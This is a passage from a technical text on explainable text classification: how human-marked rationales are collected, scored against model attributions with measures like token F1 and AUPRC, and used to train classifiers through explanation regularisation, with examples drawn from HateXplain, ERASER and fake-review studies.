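Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, therefore recommend choosing the score according to how people marked the evidence. If people marked all of it and the model highlights only a few words, they recommend *precision*, the share of the model's words that the human also marked. *Recall*, the share of the human's words that the model also highlighted, is more useful when people marked only some of the evidence and the model highlights all it can find. They found that very few studies explicitly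 ask people to mark all the evidence, and that most instructions don't make clear whether they should.

### How instructions and software change the marks

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave crowd workers the same 100 short film reviews, with their labels, under seven sets of instructions. Workers marked the fewest words, 21 per cent, and agreed with one another most when told to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident of the label. They marked the most words, 45 per cent, when shown examples with complete phrases highlighted.

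These differences affected which attribution method scored best. Chiang and Lee compared the workers' marks with the words that several methods selected for a BERT classifier. One method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Under the removal instruction, it matched the workers' marks better than ordinary gradients did (0.47 against 0.42). With the phrase examples, ordinary gradients did better (0.41 against 0.34), although the model and the reviews were the same.

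The choice of workers also mattered. On a second dataset, where workers marked words in common-sense questions, those with approval rates above 80 per cent marked nothing in about 17 per cent of their responses, although the instructions said that such responses would be rejected. Among workers with rates above 95 per cent, the figure was 1.7 per cent. Some of these workers still marked only the first word or picked words at random, so Chiang and Lee selected reliable workers by hand before comparing instructions.

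Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, found that the marking software could affect how much people marked more than the wording of the instructions did. Their 332 participants labelled ten film reviews and marked evidence for the labels they chose. The share of words marked did not differ significantly across six versions of the instructions. But the median participant marked 14.2 per cent of the words when participants could drag the cursor across a phrase, and 5.7 per cent when they had to click each word separately. In one review, half of the participants marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen" when they could drag, compared with a sixth when they could not.

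The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Chiang and Lee also found no clear pattern when they only reworded a vague request, such as asking for words that "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. The large changes came from a precise test for each word and from worked examples.

### Labels and rationales in HateXplain

The film-review rationales used for training came from one person. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three annotators label each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network, as hate speech, offensive or normal. They used the majority label and set aside the 919 posts on which all three annotators chose different labels.

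If the majority label was hate speech or offensive, two or three annotators marked the words that justified it. Some had not labelled the post themselves, so they were justifying a label that others had chosen. The annotators marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post had 23.4 tokens. Posts labelled normal have no rationale.

To use the marks in training, Mathew and colleagues merged them into one set of weights per post. They gave each token a 1 or 0 from each annotator, averaged these numbers, and applied a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

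weight of token *i* = exp(*a*(*i*)/τ) / Σ exp(*a*(*j*)/τ)

Here *a*(*i*) is the token's average mark, the sum runs over all tokens *j* in the post, and τ is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose three people mark the running example. All three mark "dull", two mark "lifeless" and one marks "wastes", so the averages are 1, 0.67 and 0.33. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11, and each of the seven unmarked tokens gets 0.08, so more than half of the weight goes to words that nobody marked. Lowering τ to 0.2 fixes this but exaggerates the differences between the marked words, giving "dull" 0.79, "lifeless" 0.15 and "wastes" 0.03. Mathew and colleagues chose the temperature by testing values on held-out posts.

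### Scoring the overlap

Suppose an attribution method gives Model B's top three tokens as "film", "wastes" and "?", and the annotator marked "dull", "lifeless" and "wastes". Only "wastes" is in both lists. Precision, the share of the model's top tokens that the annotator marked, is therefore 1/3. Recall, the share of the annotator's tokens that are among the model's top three, is also 1/3.

*Token F1* combines the two:

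F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Model B's token F1 is 0.33. *Token intersection-over-union* divides the number of tokens in both the human's evidence and the model's by the number in at least one of them. For Model B, this is 1/5, or 0.2. For a single text, the two scores always rank models in the same order.

ERASER's *intersection-over-union F1*, or IOU F1, compares whole passages instead of individual tokens. It counts a model's passage as a match if its intersection-over-union with one of the human's passages is above 0.5, then calculates F1 from the number of matching passages.

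The table shows what happens if the annotator drags across two phrases, "dull , lifeless film" and "wastes its cast", instead of clicking three words. Model A's highlighted tokens are "dull", "lifeless" and "wastes" throughout.

| Score | Model A, three words marked | Model B, three words marked | Model A, two phrases marked | Model B, two phrases marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
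| Recall | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Token F1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Token intersection-over-union | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| IOU F1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Dragging narrows the gap in token F1 from 0.67 to 0.20, partly because "film" now counts as a match for Model B. IOU F1 no longer distinguishes the models, because no single word covers more than half of either phrase.

Even 0.33 is only slightly above chance, since picking three of the ten tokens at random would give an average token F1 of 0.30. Chiang and Lee used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance by setting the agreement expected by chance to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. Model B and the annotator agree on six of the ten tokens (both mark one and both leave five unmarked), and chance would give an average of 5.8. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.05.

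All these scores need a fixed set of highlighted words, but most attribution methods give every word a number, so researchers usually keep only the few highest-ranked words. Mathew and colleagues kept five, close to the average number that people marked. On a post where people marked only two words, even a perfect ranking then gets a token F1 of only 0.57.

Ranking scores don't need a cut-off. One of them, the area under the precision-recall curve (*AUPRC*), uses the precision and recall after each token in the model's ranking. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each word the human marked. Suppose Model B's ranking begins "?", "wastes", "film", "dull", "cast", "lifeless". Precision is 1/2 at "wastes", 2/4 at "dull" and 3/6 at "lifeless", so the score is 0.5. Model A, which ranks the three marked words first, scores 1.

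*AUC* usually means the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Model B orders 15 of the 21 such pairs in this example correctly, so its AUC is 0.71, where 0.5 is chance level. That score is too favorable for a model that ranks a question mark first. AUPRC reflects this serious mistake better because it puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Some papers use "AUC" to mean AUPRC, so readers need to check which one is reported.

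The same score can be good on one dataset and poor on another. In ERASER, randomly assigned word scores had an AUPRC of 0.014 on the clinical trials and 0.594 on the common-sense questions. On those questions, LIME scored 0.544 and gradients 0.585, both slightly worse than random.

It is also useful to compare a model's score with how well people agree with one another. DeYoung and colleagues report that individual annotators' marks had an average F1 of 0.80 against the majority's on film reviews and 0.62 on BoolQ. These figures are somewhat inflated because the majority includes each annotator's own marks. Sullivan and colleagues found much lower agreement about evidence on their film reviews, with a chance-corrected score of around 0.3, although annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels. A model that scores well below 1 may therefore match one annotator about as well as another person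 would.

### Do the best classifiers have the best evidence?

Mathew and colleagues tested several classifiers on HateXplain. CNN-GRU and BiRNN are fairly small neural networks, and BERT is a larger one. "With rationales" means that training also pushed the model's attention weights towards the merged human marks. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Model, and how its words were scored | Accuracy | Token F1 | IOU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
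|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU, LIME | 62.7% | 0.385 | 0.167 | 0.648 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| BiRNN, LIME | 59.5% | 0.361 | 0.162 | 0.605 | 0.421 | −0.051 |
| BiRNN with attention, attention | 62.1% | 0.369 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN with attention, LIME | 62.1% | 0.386 | 0.162 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| BiRNN with rationales, attention | 62.9% | 0.506 | 0.222 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
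| BiRNN with rationales, LIME | 62.9% | 0.407 | 0.174 | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT, attention | 69.0% | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, LIME | 69.0% | 0.468 | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT with rationales, attention | 69.8% | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT with rationales, LIME | 69.8% | 0.452 | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The BiRNN with rationales has the best overlap with human evidence on all three scores, but its accuracy is about seven points lower than that of the most accurate classifier, BERT with rationales. Mathew and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to choose a model, and that a slightly less accurate one with better evidence may be preferable for some tasks.

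Accuracy and evidence quality may still be related. Among the models trained only on labels, BERT is the most accurate and has the highest token F1 and AUPRC. But it also has the lowest IOU F1, possibly because its top five words are scattered and rarely cover enough of a marked phrase. Whether BERT has better evidence than the smaller networks therefore depends on the score used.

The models rank in yet another order on faithfulness. CNN-GRU has the best sufficiency, and BERT with rationales has the best comprehensiveness when the words are chosen with LIME.

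ERASER allows a cleaner comparison because it includes a select-then-predict model trained both with and without human rationales. On e-SNLI, the version trained with rationales had a classification F1 of 0.917 and the version trained without them had 0.903, but their token F1 scores were 0.692 and 0.379. Two versions of a model can therefore label almost equally well while selecting very different evidence. On film reviews, the version trained without rationales had the higher token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but a far lower IOU F1 (0.012 against 0.124).

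These models are all several years old and much smaller than current language models, so their scores are a poor guide to how well today's classifiers match human evidence. But the problems with the scores don't depend on model size.

### Why averages mislead

A single average overlap score mixes correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose two classifiers label 100 reviews each, and we count the evidence as matching if token F1 is at least 0.5. The counts below are invented.

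| Outcome | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, matching evidence | 60 | 40 |
| Right label, other evidence | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong label, matching evidence | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong label, other evidence | 20 | 0 |

Both classifiers are 80 per cent accurate, and both match human evidence on 60 per cent of the reviews. But three-quarters of P's correct labels come with matching evidence, compared with half of Q's. Q therefore has twice as many predictions like Model B's, where the label is correct but the evidence doesn't match. Q's errors also differ from P's in that all of them come with matching evidence.

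Overlap on a wrong prediction deserves no credit as a right reason, because the model may have treated the marked words as evidence for another label. Reporting overlap separately for correct and incorrect predictions avoids giving that credit. Counting predictions in four groups, by whether the label is correct and whether the evidence matches, is better still, because an average can hide differences between predictions. An average token F1 of 0.5 among the correct predictions could mean that every prediction scored 0.5, or that half scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

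Mathew and colleagues give an example that covers three of the four outcomes. Annotators labelled an antisemitic post endorsing genocide as hate speech. The smaller networks gave the same label, but the words LIME picked out varied between networks and included some the annotators had not marked. For BERT, LIME picked out several of the annotators' words, but BERT labelled the post as offensive rather than as hate speech.

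The average overlap score on HateXplain also leaves out the normal posts, about 41 per cent of those with an agreed label, because nobody marked evidence in them. If a classifier wrongly labels "I am a gay man" as hate speech, there is no human rationale to compare with its evidence. The score therefore misses the kind of mistake that first made identity terms a concern.

### Errors from the attribution method

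An overlap score compares human marks with the words an attribution method selected, which may not be the words the model relied on, so the method's errors carry over into the score. For example, a tool that always highlights negative adjectives and verbs would give Model B a token F1 of 1, whatever words the model used. Model A would score 0 if a tool wrongly highlighted "film", "that" and "?" for it.

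HateXplain's highest overlap scores came from a BiRNN trained with human rationales. That training raised the model's token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506 when the words were chosen by attention weights, but only from 0.386 to 0.407 when they were chosen by LIME. The training rewarded attention weights for resembling human marks, so the first increase shows mainly that the training worked as designed. The smaller increase with LIME suggests that the evidence behind the predictions changed much less. LIME makes errors too, but for this model its words scored better than the attention-based ones on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so its lower overlap score is more believable.

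## Disagreement and gaps in human-marked evidence

Overlap scores treat the annotator's marks as the correct answer. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can test that assumption by measuring how a model responds when it sees only the marked words or everything except them. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied both scores to the human rationales in six datasets, using four kinds of model. The rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, average comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

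### Faults in the marks and faults in the model

A bad score can mean that the annotator left out some of the evidence or that the model never learned the task properly. Carton and colleagues give four examples. The table converts their sufficiency scores to the scale that DeYoung and colleagues use, where lower is better.

| Text and marked evidence | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Problem | Whose fault |
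|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage gives the release date of the album *No Way Out*, and a claim states the year. The marked words leave out the album's title. | 0.995 | 0.224 | Missing context | Annotator's |
| A comment to a Wikipedia editor contains two personal attacks. The annotator marked one. | 0 | 0.001 | Unmarked duplicate evidence | Annotator's |
| One sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch, and the other that he is "laying down" on it. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying". | 0.998 | 0.999 | A rule the model never learned | Model's |
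| A friendly comment ends "have a good one". The annotator marked nothing. | 0.029 | 0 | A bias towards the label "no attack" | Model's |

In the album example, a reader who sees only the marked words can't tell what "It" refers to in "It was released on July 1, 1997", so low confidence is the right response.

Removing one of the two personal attacks changes nothing because the other remains, as with Model C's duplicated evidence. The annotators of this dataset were told to mark every attack, not just "enough" evidence, so the gap is a mistake.

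Deleting "sits" and "laying" changes the prediction almost completely, so the model relies on them, but the two words alone aren't enough to produce the prediction. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned that the two postures conflict. That explanation is debatable, because the marked words also leave out that both sentences are about the same man, and a person who saw only "sits" and "laying" would have to guess that.

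The annotator of the friendly comment did nothing wrong, since there was no attack to mark. The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for such biases by measuring *N*, the drop in probability when the model receives an empty text instead of the full one. In the notation used here,

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / *N*

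normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / *N*

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The sufficiency of an empty rationale equals *N*, so its normalised sufficiency is 0, as it should be. Model B's probability for "negative" was 0.95 on the full review and 0.50 on an empty text, so *N* is 0.45. The human rationale's scores of 0.35 and 0.05 become 0.22 and 0.11. Their average is a sixth, which was also the rationale's share of the prediction in the Shapley calculation.

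This correction removed some apparent differences between labels. For fact-checking claims, the marked evidence had seemed to matter more when it refuted a claim than when it supported one, and most of that gap disappeared. A similar gap between negative and positive film reviews remained.

A model trained on full texts may misclassify the marked words alone because they lack evidence or because the model is unfamiliar with fragments. Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on only the marked words, which helps to distinguish these causes. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, this model classified the marked words considerably more accurately than one trained on full texts. The marks may therefore contain more evidence than their sufficiency score suggests. But annotators marked close to 40 per cent of the words in entailment pairs and only 16 per cent in neutral ones, so the retrained model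 could have learned the label partly from how much they marked.

How much harm it does when an annotator misses a word depends on the task. When Carton and colleagues removed a growing random share of the marked words from the rationales for film reviews, sufficiency worsened slowly but comprehensiveness fell fast. The words mostly duplicated one another, so the remaining marked words still justified the label, but any word left unmarked could also support it by itself. On sentence pairs, sufficiency worsened fast because the words depended on one another, so a rationale missing even one word may no longer justify the label.

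### Why people leave evidence out

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, draws on psychology to argue that people can often give the right label even when they cannot give a valid explanation. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why in detail. Everyday explanations also skip steps that seem obvious. In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the second describes only the bikers on a stone road. The annotator explained the label by saying that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is irrelevant to the label.

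Annotation instructions also leave gaps in the marked evidence. A film review can contain both praise and criticism, and its label depends on which outweighs the other, yet researchers usually ask annotators to mark only the words that support the label. A model that gives some weight to the praise in a negative review is using the evidence correctly, but that praise counts as a mismatch in an overlap score.

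Tan also cites research showing that people report their own mental processes inaccurately. In admission decisions, for example, people can use legitimate information to justify a preference that is really based on race. This matters less for the three-condition definition, which concerns the evidence a person would cite rather than what caused their decision. But a model whose evidence matches human rationales may still decide differently from people.

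### Groups that mark different words

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* is based on 7,458 annotations by 744 people. The researchers recruited six equal groups: Black, Latino and White annotators under 36, and the same three groups over 37. The annotators labelled sentences from reviews in two datasets, DynaSent and SST-2, and answered common-sense questions from CoS-E. One person from each group annotated each text. The researchers compared evidence only on texts where all six had chosen the same label, which left 209 texts from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E.

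The groups' evidence differed even on these texts. White annotators' marks resembled those of the other groups most, and young Black annotators' marks resembled them least, except on the common-sense questions. Careful annotators can still differ. For example, one question asks where you would find people standing in a line outside. Someone who answers "bus depot" might mark "people standing" or "a line outside", and either is a sensible reason.

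The researchers then compared the groups' marks with the evidence of 16 transformer models. They used two attribution methods, one that combines attention weights across layers (*attention rollout*) and one that passes relevance scores back from the output to the words (*layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP). On the reviews, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except on SST-2, where they matched younger white annotators better than older ones. The paper's summary is that models align best with "older and/or white annotators", but the groups barely differed on the common-sense questions.

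These gaps are modest. With LRP, the average token F1 was 0.29, and the best- and worst-matched groups differed by 0.054. Only one person per group annotated each text, so individual habits add noise to the comparison. The gaps are unlikely to arise because some groups marked more words than others, since the researchers adjusted the number of words they took from each model to the share that each group typically marked. They suspect that the gaps come from the texts, because age groups write differently and the models may have learned mostly from one group's writing.

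A model's accuracy for a group did not predict how well the evidence it used matched the evidence that group marked. A developer who checks only that a classifier is equally accurate for every group would miss differences in that match.

Larger models generally labelled better but matched human evidence less well. With attention rollout, the correlation between model size and token F1 was negative and significant on all three datasets. With LRP, it was significantly negative only on DynaSent and significantly positive on the common-sense questions, so the result depends partly on the attribution method. The negative correlations could mean that larger models rely on other evidence, or that attention rollout describes larger models less accurately. The gap between groups did not shrink with size. Even the largest of the 16 models were small by current standards, so extending the trend to today's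 language models would be a guess.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

If some annotators are careless, a simple majority vote gives them too much influence. *MARTA* (Arous, Dolamic and colleagues, 2021) estimates how reliable each annotator is while it trains the classifier. It assumes that annotator *j* has the same probability, *r*(*j*), of giving the true label and of judging correctly whether a sentence is evidence for it. The system repeatedly estimates the labels, the important sentences and the annotators' reliabilities, then retrains the classifier and its attention to fit those estimates.

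Suppose a worker with a reliability of 0.9 marks a sentence as evidence, and two workers with reliabilities of 0.6 do not. The probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the sentence is evidence, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it isn't. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the sentence is evidence with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, but a majority vote would reject it.

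Arous and colleagues tested the system on two tasks: deciding whether a Wikipedia article describes a technology that companies commonly use, and deciding whether an Amazon review is about a book. It had the best classification F1 on both, 0.680 against 0.618 for the next best method on Wikipedia and 0.960 against 0.952 on Amazon. The system selected 71.1 per cent of the sentences that workers had marked on Wikipedia and 61.3 per cent on Amazon, but workers had marked only 21.7 and 27.0 per cent of the sentences it selected. The researchers explain that workers tended to mark a single sentence while the system selected several relevant ones. If so, incomplete marking accounts for much of the low precision.

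They also credit the reliability weights with large gains over a simpler version of their model. But the simpler version used no rationales, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of weighting workers from the benefit of having their rationales. A version that used the rationales but weighted all workers equally would have shown the difference.

A more basic worry is that the system rates workers partly by how much they agree with one another and with the classifier. If young Black annotators consistently mark different words from everyone else, and have good reasons for doing so, the system may rate them as unreliable and give their markings less weight. This risk is serious when workers are judging whether a post is hateful, though small when they are judging whether a review is about a book.

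### Keeping the disagreement

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses VariErrNLI, a dataset that tries to separate real disagreement from mistakes with a second round of annotation. Four annotators labelled about 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. If nobody accepts an explanation in the second round, it was probably a mistake. If two opposite labels both have explanations that people accept, the disagreement is probably real.

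*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) adds that the four annotators in this dataset used the labels in different proportions and that some pairs agreed more than others, so some of the variation comes from the annotators rather than from ambiguous sentences. An annotator's reasons can also change while the label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* had the same annotators judge statements against a text and then against an image, and examined the 170 statements where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 391 cases an annotator clearly kept the same label, and in 157 of those the reason was different.

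*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining annotators' marks before training. Suppose again that all three annotators mark "dull", two mark "lifeless" and one marks "wastes". A *hard* rationale keeps the words most annotators marked, "dull" and "lifeless". A *union* keeps all three words. A *soft* rationale gives the words graded weights, like HateXplain's merged marks. In the soft set-up, the label is also a distribution, so if two of three annotators choose "hate speech", the model learns to give that label a probability of about 0.67.

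The researchers used HateXplain and HateBRXplain, a collection of Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Annotators agreed much more about evidence in the Brazilian data, where their average token intersection-over-union was 0.67, compared with 0.35 in HateXplain. The table gives results for one of the two training methods, which pushes a BERT model's attention towards the words annotators marked. *Label divergence* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the split in annotators' labels, and lower is better.

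| Data and marks used in training | Accuracy | Label divergence | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, hard | 69.6% | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| HateXplain, union | 67.4% | 0.124 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| HateXplain, soft | 68.4% | 0.120 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| HateBRXplain, hard | 90.4% | 0.061 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| HateBRXplain, union | 89.7% | 0.063 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| HateBRXplain, soft | 90.9% | 0.048 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

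Soft training brought the predicted probabilities closer to the annotators' split on both datasets, with little or no loss of accuracy. The overlap between the models' evidence and the human marks rose on HateXplain, where people disagree more, and fell on HateBRXplain, where they disagree less. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations generally do better, which is a generous reading of these figures because they found no significant differences between the hard and soft approaches on HateXplain and ran each model with only one random seed. The overlap scores also have the same weakness as the earlier HateXplain scores, since they come from attention weights that the training had pushed towards the marks.

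In one HateXplain example, two annotators labelled a post about immigration and "islamic culture refugees" as hate speech, and the third labelled it offensive. Only the third marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". The hard model predicted hate speech and highlighted exactly the words that at least two annotators had marked. The soft model highlighted every word that any annotator had marked, including the three that only the third chose. But it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hate speech" 0.3, roughly the reverse of the annotators' split.

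### Predictive features that nobody marks

Better marking and better ways of combining marks still leave out evidence that no annotator would think of. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such evidence is common in images. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give it the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues propose that the classifier is responding to real patterns that people can't see, rather than malfunctioning, as many researchers had thought.

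For a task with two labels, *y* = +1 or −1, they define a feature *f* as *useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[*y* × *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also *robust* if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each image:

E[min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether it is robust or not.

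To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image imperceptibly so that an existing classifier put it in another category, then relabelled it with that category. All the dogs might become "cats", though people would still see dogs. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal ones. If it had learned what dogs look like to people, it would have labelled every dog in the test a cat. It got 43.7 per cent right on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, compared with 95.3 per cent for a classifier with ordinary training. It must therefore have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds in normal images.

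If a pattern predicts the label in images the classifier has never seen, people's inability to see it is a weak reason to call it a mistake. A classifier that relied on the pattern would still count as unreliable under the three-condition definition.

But a predictive pattern may still be an accident of how the data were collected. The test images came from the same source as the training images, and Model B's question mark would also predict the labels of test data from the same source as its training data. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares some of these features to lens flares, which come from the camera rather than the scene but can still help with prediction. He calls for a theory that could separate such artefacts from real features that only machines can detect.

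*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features entangled with patterns people recognise from those that are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) suggests that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data and exploit blind spots in one particular trained model.

It makes little sense to use human rationales as the standard for detecting fake hotel reviews, because people can hardly do the task. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues collected 400 genuine positive reviews of Chicago hotels and paid people a dollar each to invent 400 more. Three students who tried to tell them apart got 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 per cent right, and the last two scores were not significantly better than guessing. A classifier that used word patterns got nearly 90 per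 cent right.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used an extended version of this collection, in which "Chicago" was one of the words most strongly associated with fake reviews. Few people would mark the word as evidence of lying. A plausible explanation is that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while people who were there mention specific places. Even after a tutorial on such patterns, participants reached only about 60 per cent accuracy without further help, compared with 86.3 per cent for a simple classifier and 90.9 per cent for BERT.

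"Chicago" is better evidence than the question mark because the explanation for it gives a reason to expect the pattern elsewhere. The word would be useless for hotels in Rome, but a lack of specific places might still help identify fake reviews. Without an explanation, or a test on reviews from another source, using "Chicago" could equally have been a habit of the people who wrote these fakes.

Tan generalises from such cases by distinguishing *emulation* tasks from *discovery* tasks. In emulation tasks, the labels are people's judgements, which the model learns to imitate. In discovery tasks, the labels come from outside, such as whether a treatment worked or how popular a message became, and a model may find patterns that people don't know about. A mismatch with human evidence in a discovery task is a reason to investigate the model rather than reject it.

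### Labels that people help to define

The argument from unmarked features is much weaker for labels such as "hateful". Suppose hateful posts on every platform contained more exclamation marks than other posts. The pattern would be real, and a classifier could use it. But deleting the exclamation marks from a hateful post would leave it just as hateful, while removing its contempt for a group would make it less hateful. The reasons people give for calling a post hateful are part of what the word means, so a classifier that ignores them has learned something other than hatefulness, even if its labels are usually right.

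Fake reviews are different because no word makes a review fake. A writer who replaced "Chicago" with the name of a street would still have written a fake, because the label depends on whether the writer stayed at the hotel. The text contains only indirect signs of that. Tests that edit a text to flip its correct label therefore don't work for this task.

The reasons people give only partly settle what "hateful" means, because people disagree about it. *How we do things with words* (2019) points out that social concepts such as this often have several valid definitions, which people may contest over time. In an experiment by Ross, Rist and colleagues (*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, 2017), reading a definition moved people's opinions partly towards it but did not make them agree with one another more reliably.

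How to treat that disagreement depends on what the annotators are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes several roles for people whose ratings train language models, and the distinctions carry over to people who mark evidence:

- Annotators may stand in for the designers. If a platform wants moderators to apply its own policy on hate speech, a rationale that departs from the policy is an error, and the platform can overrule it.
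- They may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a review concerns a book. Expertise matters, disagreement is mostly noise, and weighting workers by reliability makes sense.
- They may provide evidence about what a community thinks. The spread of opinion is then the thing to measure, so a majority vote throws away the answer.
- They may have the authority to decide, as members of a representative panel. Discounting someone for disagreeing with the others would defeat the purpose.

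*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats every hate speech annotation as a valid expression of one person's perspective. This works for studying a community's opinions, but it is too permissive as a general rule. Even on the authority view, Coyne requires a judgement to reflect a reasonable view of what "harmful" means. An annotator who marks "gay" in "I am a gay man" as evidence of hatred does not meet that requirement.

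Annotators may also miss relevant evidence, even when the label is a social one. If a hostile group uses an innocent-looking code word for the people they despise, an annotator who doesn't know the code will not mark it. A classifier that relies on the word has found good evidence. Most annotators would accept that evidence once someone explained the code, but no such explanation would make them accept the exclamation marks.

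Some labels can belong to either kind of task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) lists sentiment among the tasks where disagreement may reflect several coherent readings instead of error. But many collections of film reviews take their labels from the stars the reviewer gave, which are a fact about the reviewer. The word "horror" from the earlier example is legitimate evidence for predicting the stars, but it is irrelevant to deciding what the review says about the film, for which only words like "lacks cohesion" are evidence. The texts and labels can be identical for both tasks, so a developer has to decide which task the classifier is for before an overlap score can show whether its evidence is good.

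## Training classifiers to use human-marked evidence

A developer who has trustworthy human rationales can use them to train a classifier as well as to score one. The usual way is *explanation regularisation*, which adds a penalty to training when the model's attributed evidence departs from the human rationale. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

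loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The standard classification loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The explanation loss measures the mismatch between the human rationale and the scores from an attribution method. The weight λ sets how much that mismatch counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The trained classifier doesn't need rationales for new texts.

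On the running example, Model A and Model B both give "negative" a probability of 0.95, so each has a classification loss of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. Ordinary training therefore does not favour either model. Suppose an attribution method divides one unit of importance among the ten tokens. For Model A, it gives 0.3 to each of the annotator's three words and 0.1 to "film"; for Model B, it gives 0.1 to each of the three words and 0.7 to the question mark. The human rationale gives one third to each marked word. The average absolute difference from the rationale per token is 0.02 for Model A and 0.14 for Model B. Adding this difference to the classification loss with a weight of λ = 1 gives total losses of about 0.07 and 0.19, so training now favours Model A.

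The attribution method must be fast because training runs it on every text repeatedly. Its scores must also change smoothly with the model's parameters so that training can adjust them. LIME meets neither requirement, so most researchers use gradients or attention weights.

### Penalising evidence known to be wrong

Ross and colleagues built their penalty from input gradients. Their loss has three terms:

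Σ −*y*(*n*,*k*) log *ŷ*(*n*,*k*) + λ₁ Σ [ *A*(*n*,*d*) × ∂/∂*x*(*n*,*d*) Σ log *ŷ*(*n*,*k*) ]² + λ₂ Σ θ(*i*)²

- **Right answers.** The first term is the classification loss. For example *n*, *y*(*n*,*k*) is 1 if *k* is the correct label and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*(*n*,*k*) is the model's probability for label *k*.
- **Right reasons.** In the second term, *A*(*n*,*d*) is 1 if a person has marked feature *d* as *irrelevant* to example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The term takes the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the labels, at each of those features and squares it.
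- **Regular.** The third term keeps the model's internal numbers θ small, a standard precaution against memorising the training data.

The mask *A* marks what the model should ignore, so it is the reverse of a human rationale. Ross and colleagues chose to mark irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas an irrelevant feature's gradient should be close to zero. They penalise the marked features instead of deleting them because people can mark the wrong ones.

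For a two-label classifier that adds up a weight for each word, the penalty on a word marked as irrelevant is λ₁*w*²(1 − 2*p*)², where *w* is the word's weight and *p* is the probability of either label. If Model B gives the question mark a weight of 2 and *p* is 0.95, the penalty is 3.24λ₁. Reducing the weight to 0.2 with *p* unchanged lowers the penalty to 0.03λ₁. Model B can avoid almost all of the penalty by relying instead on words that nobody marked as irrelevant.

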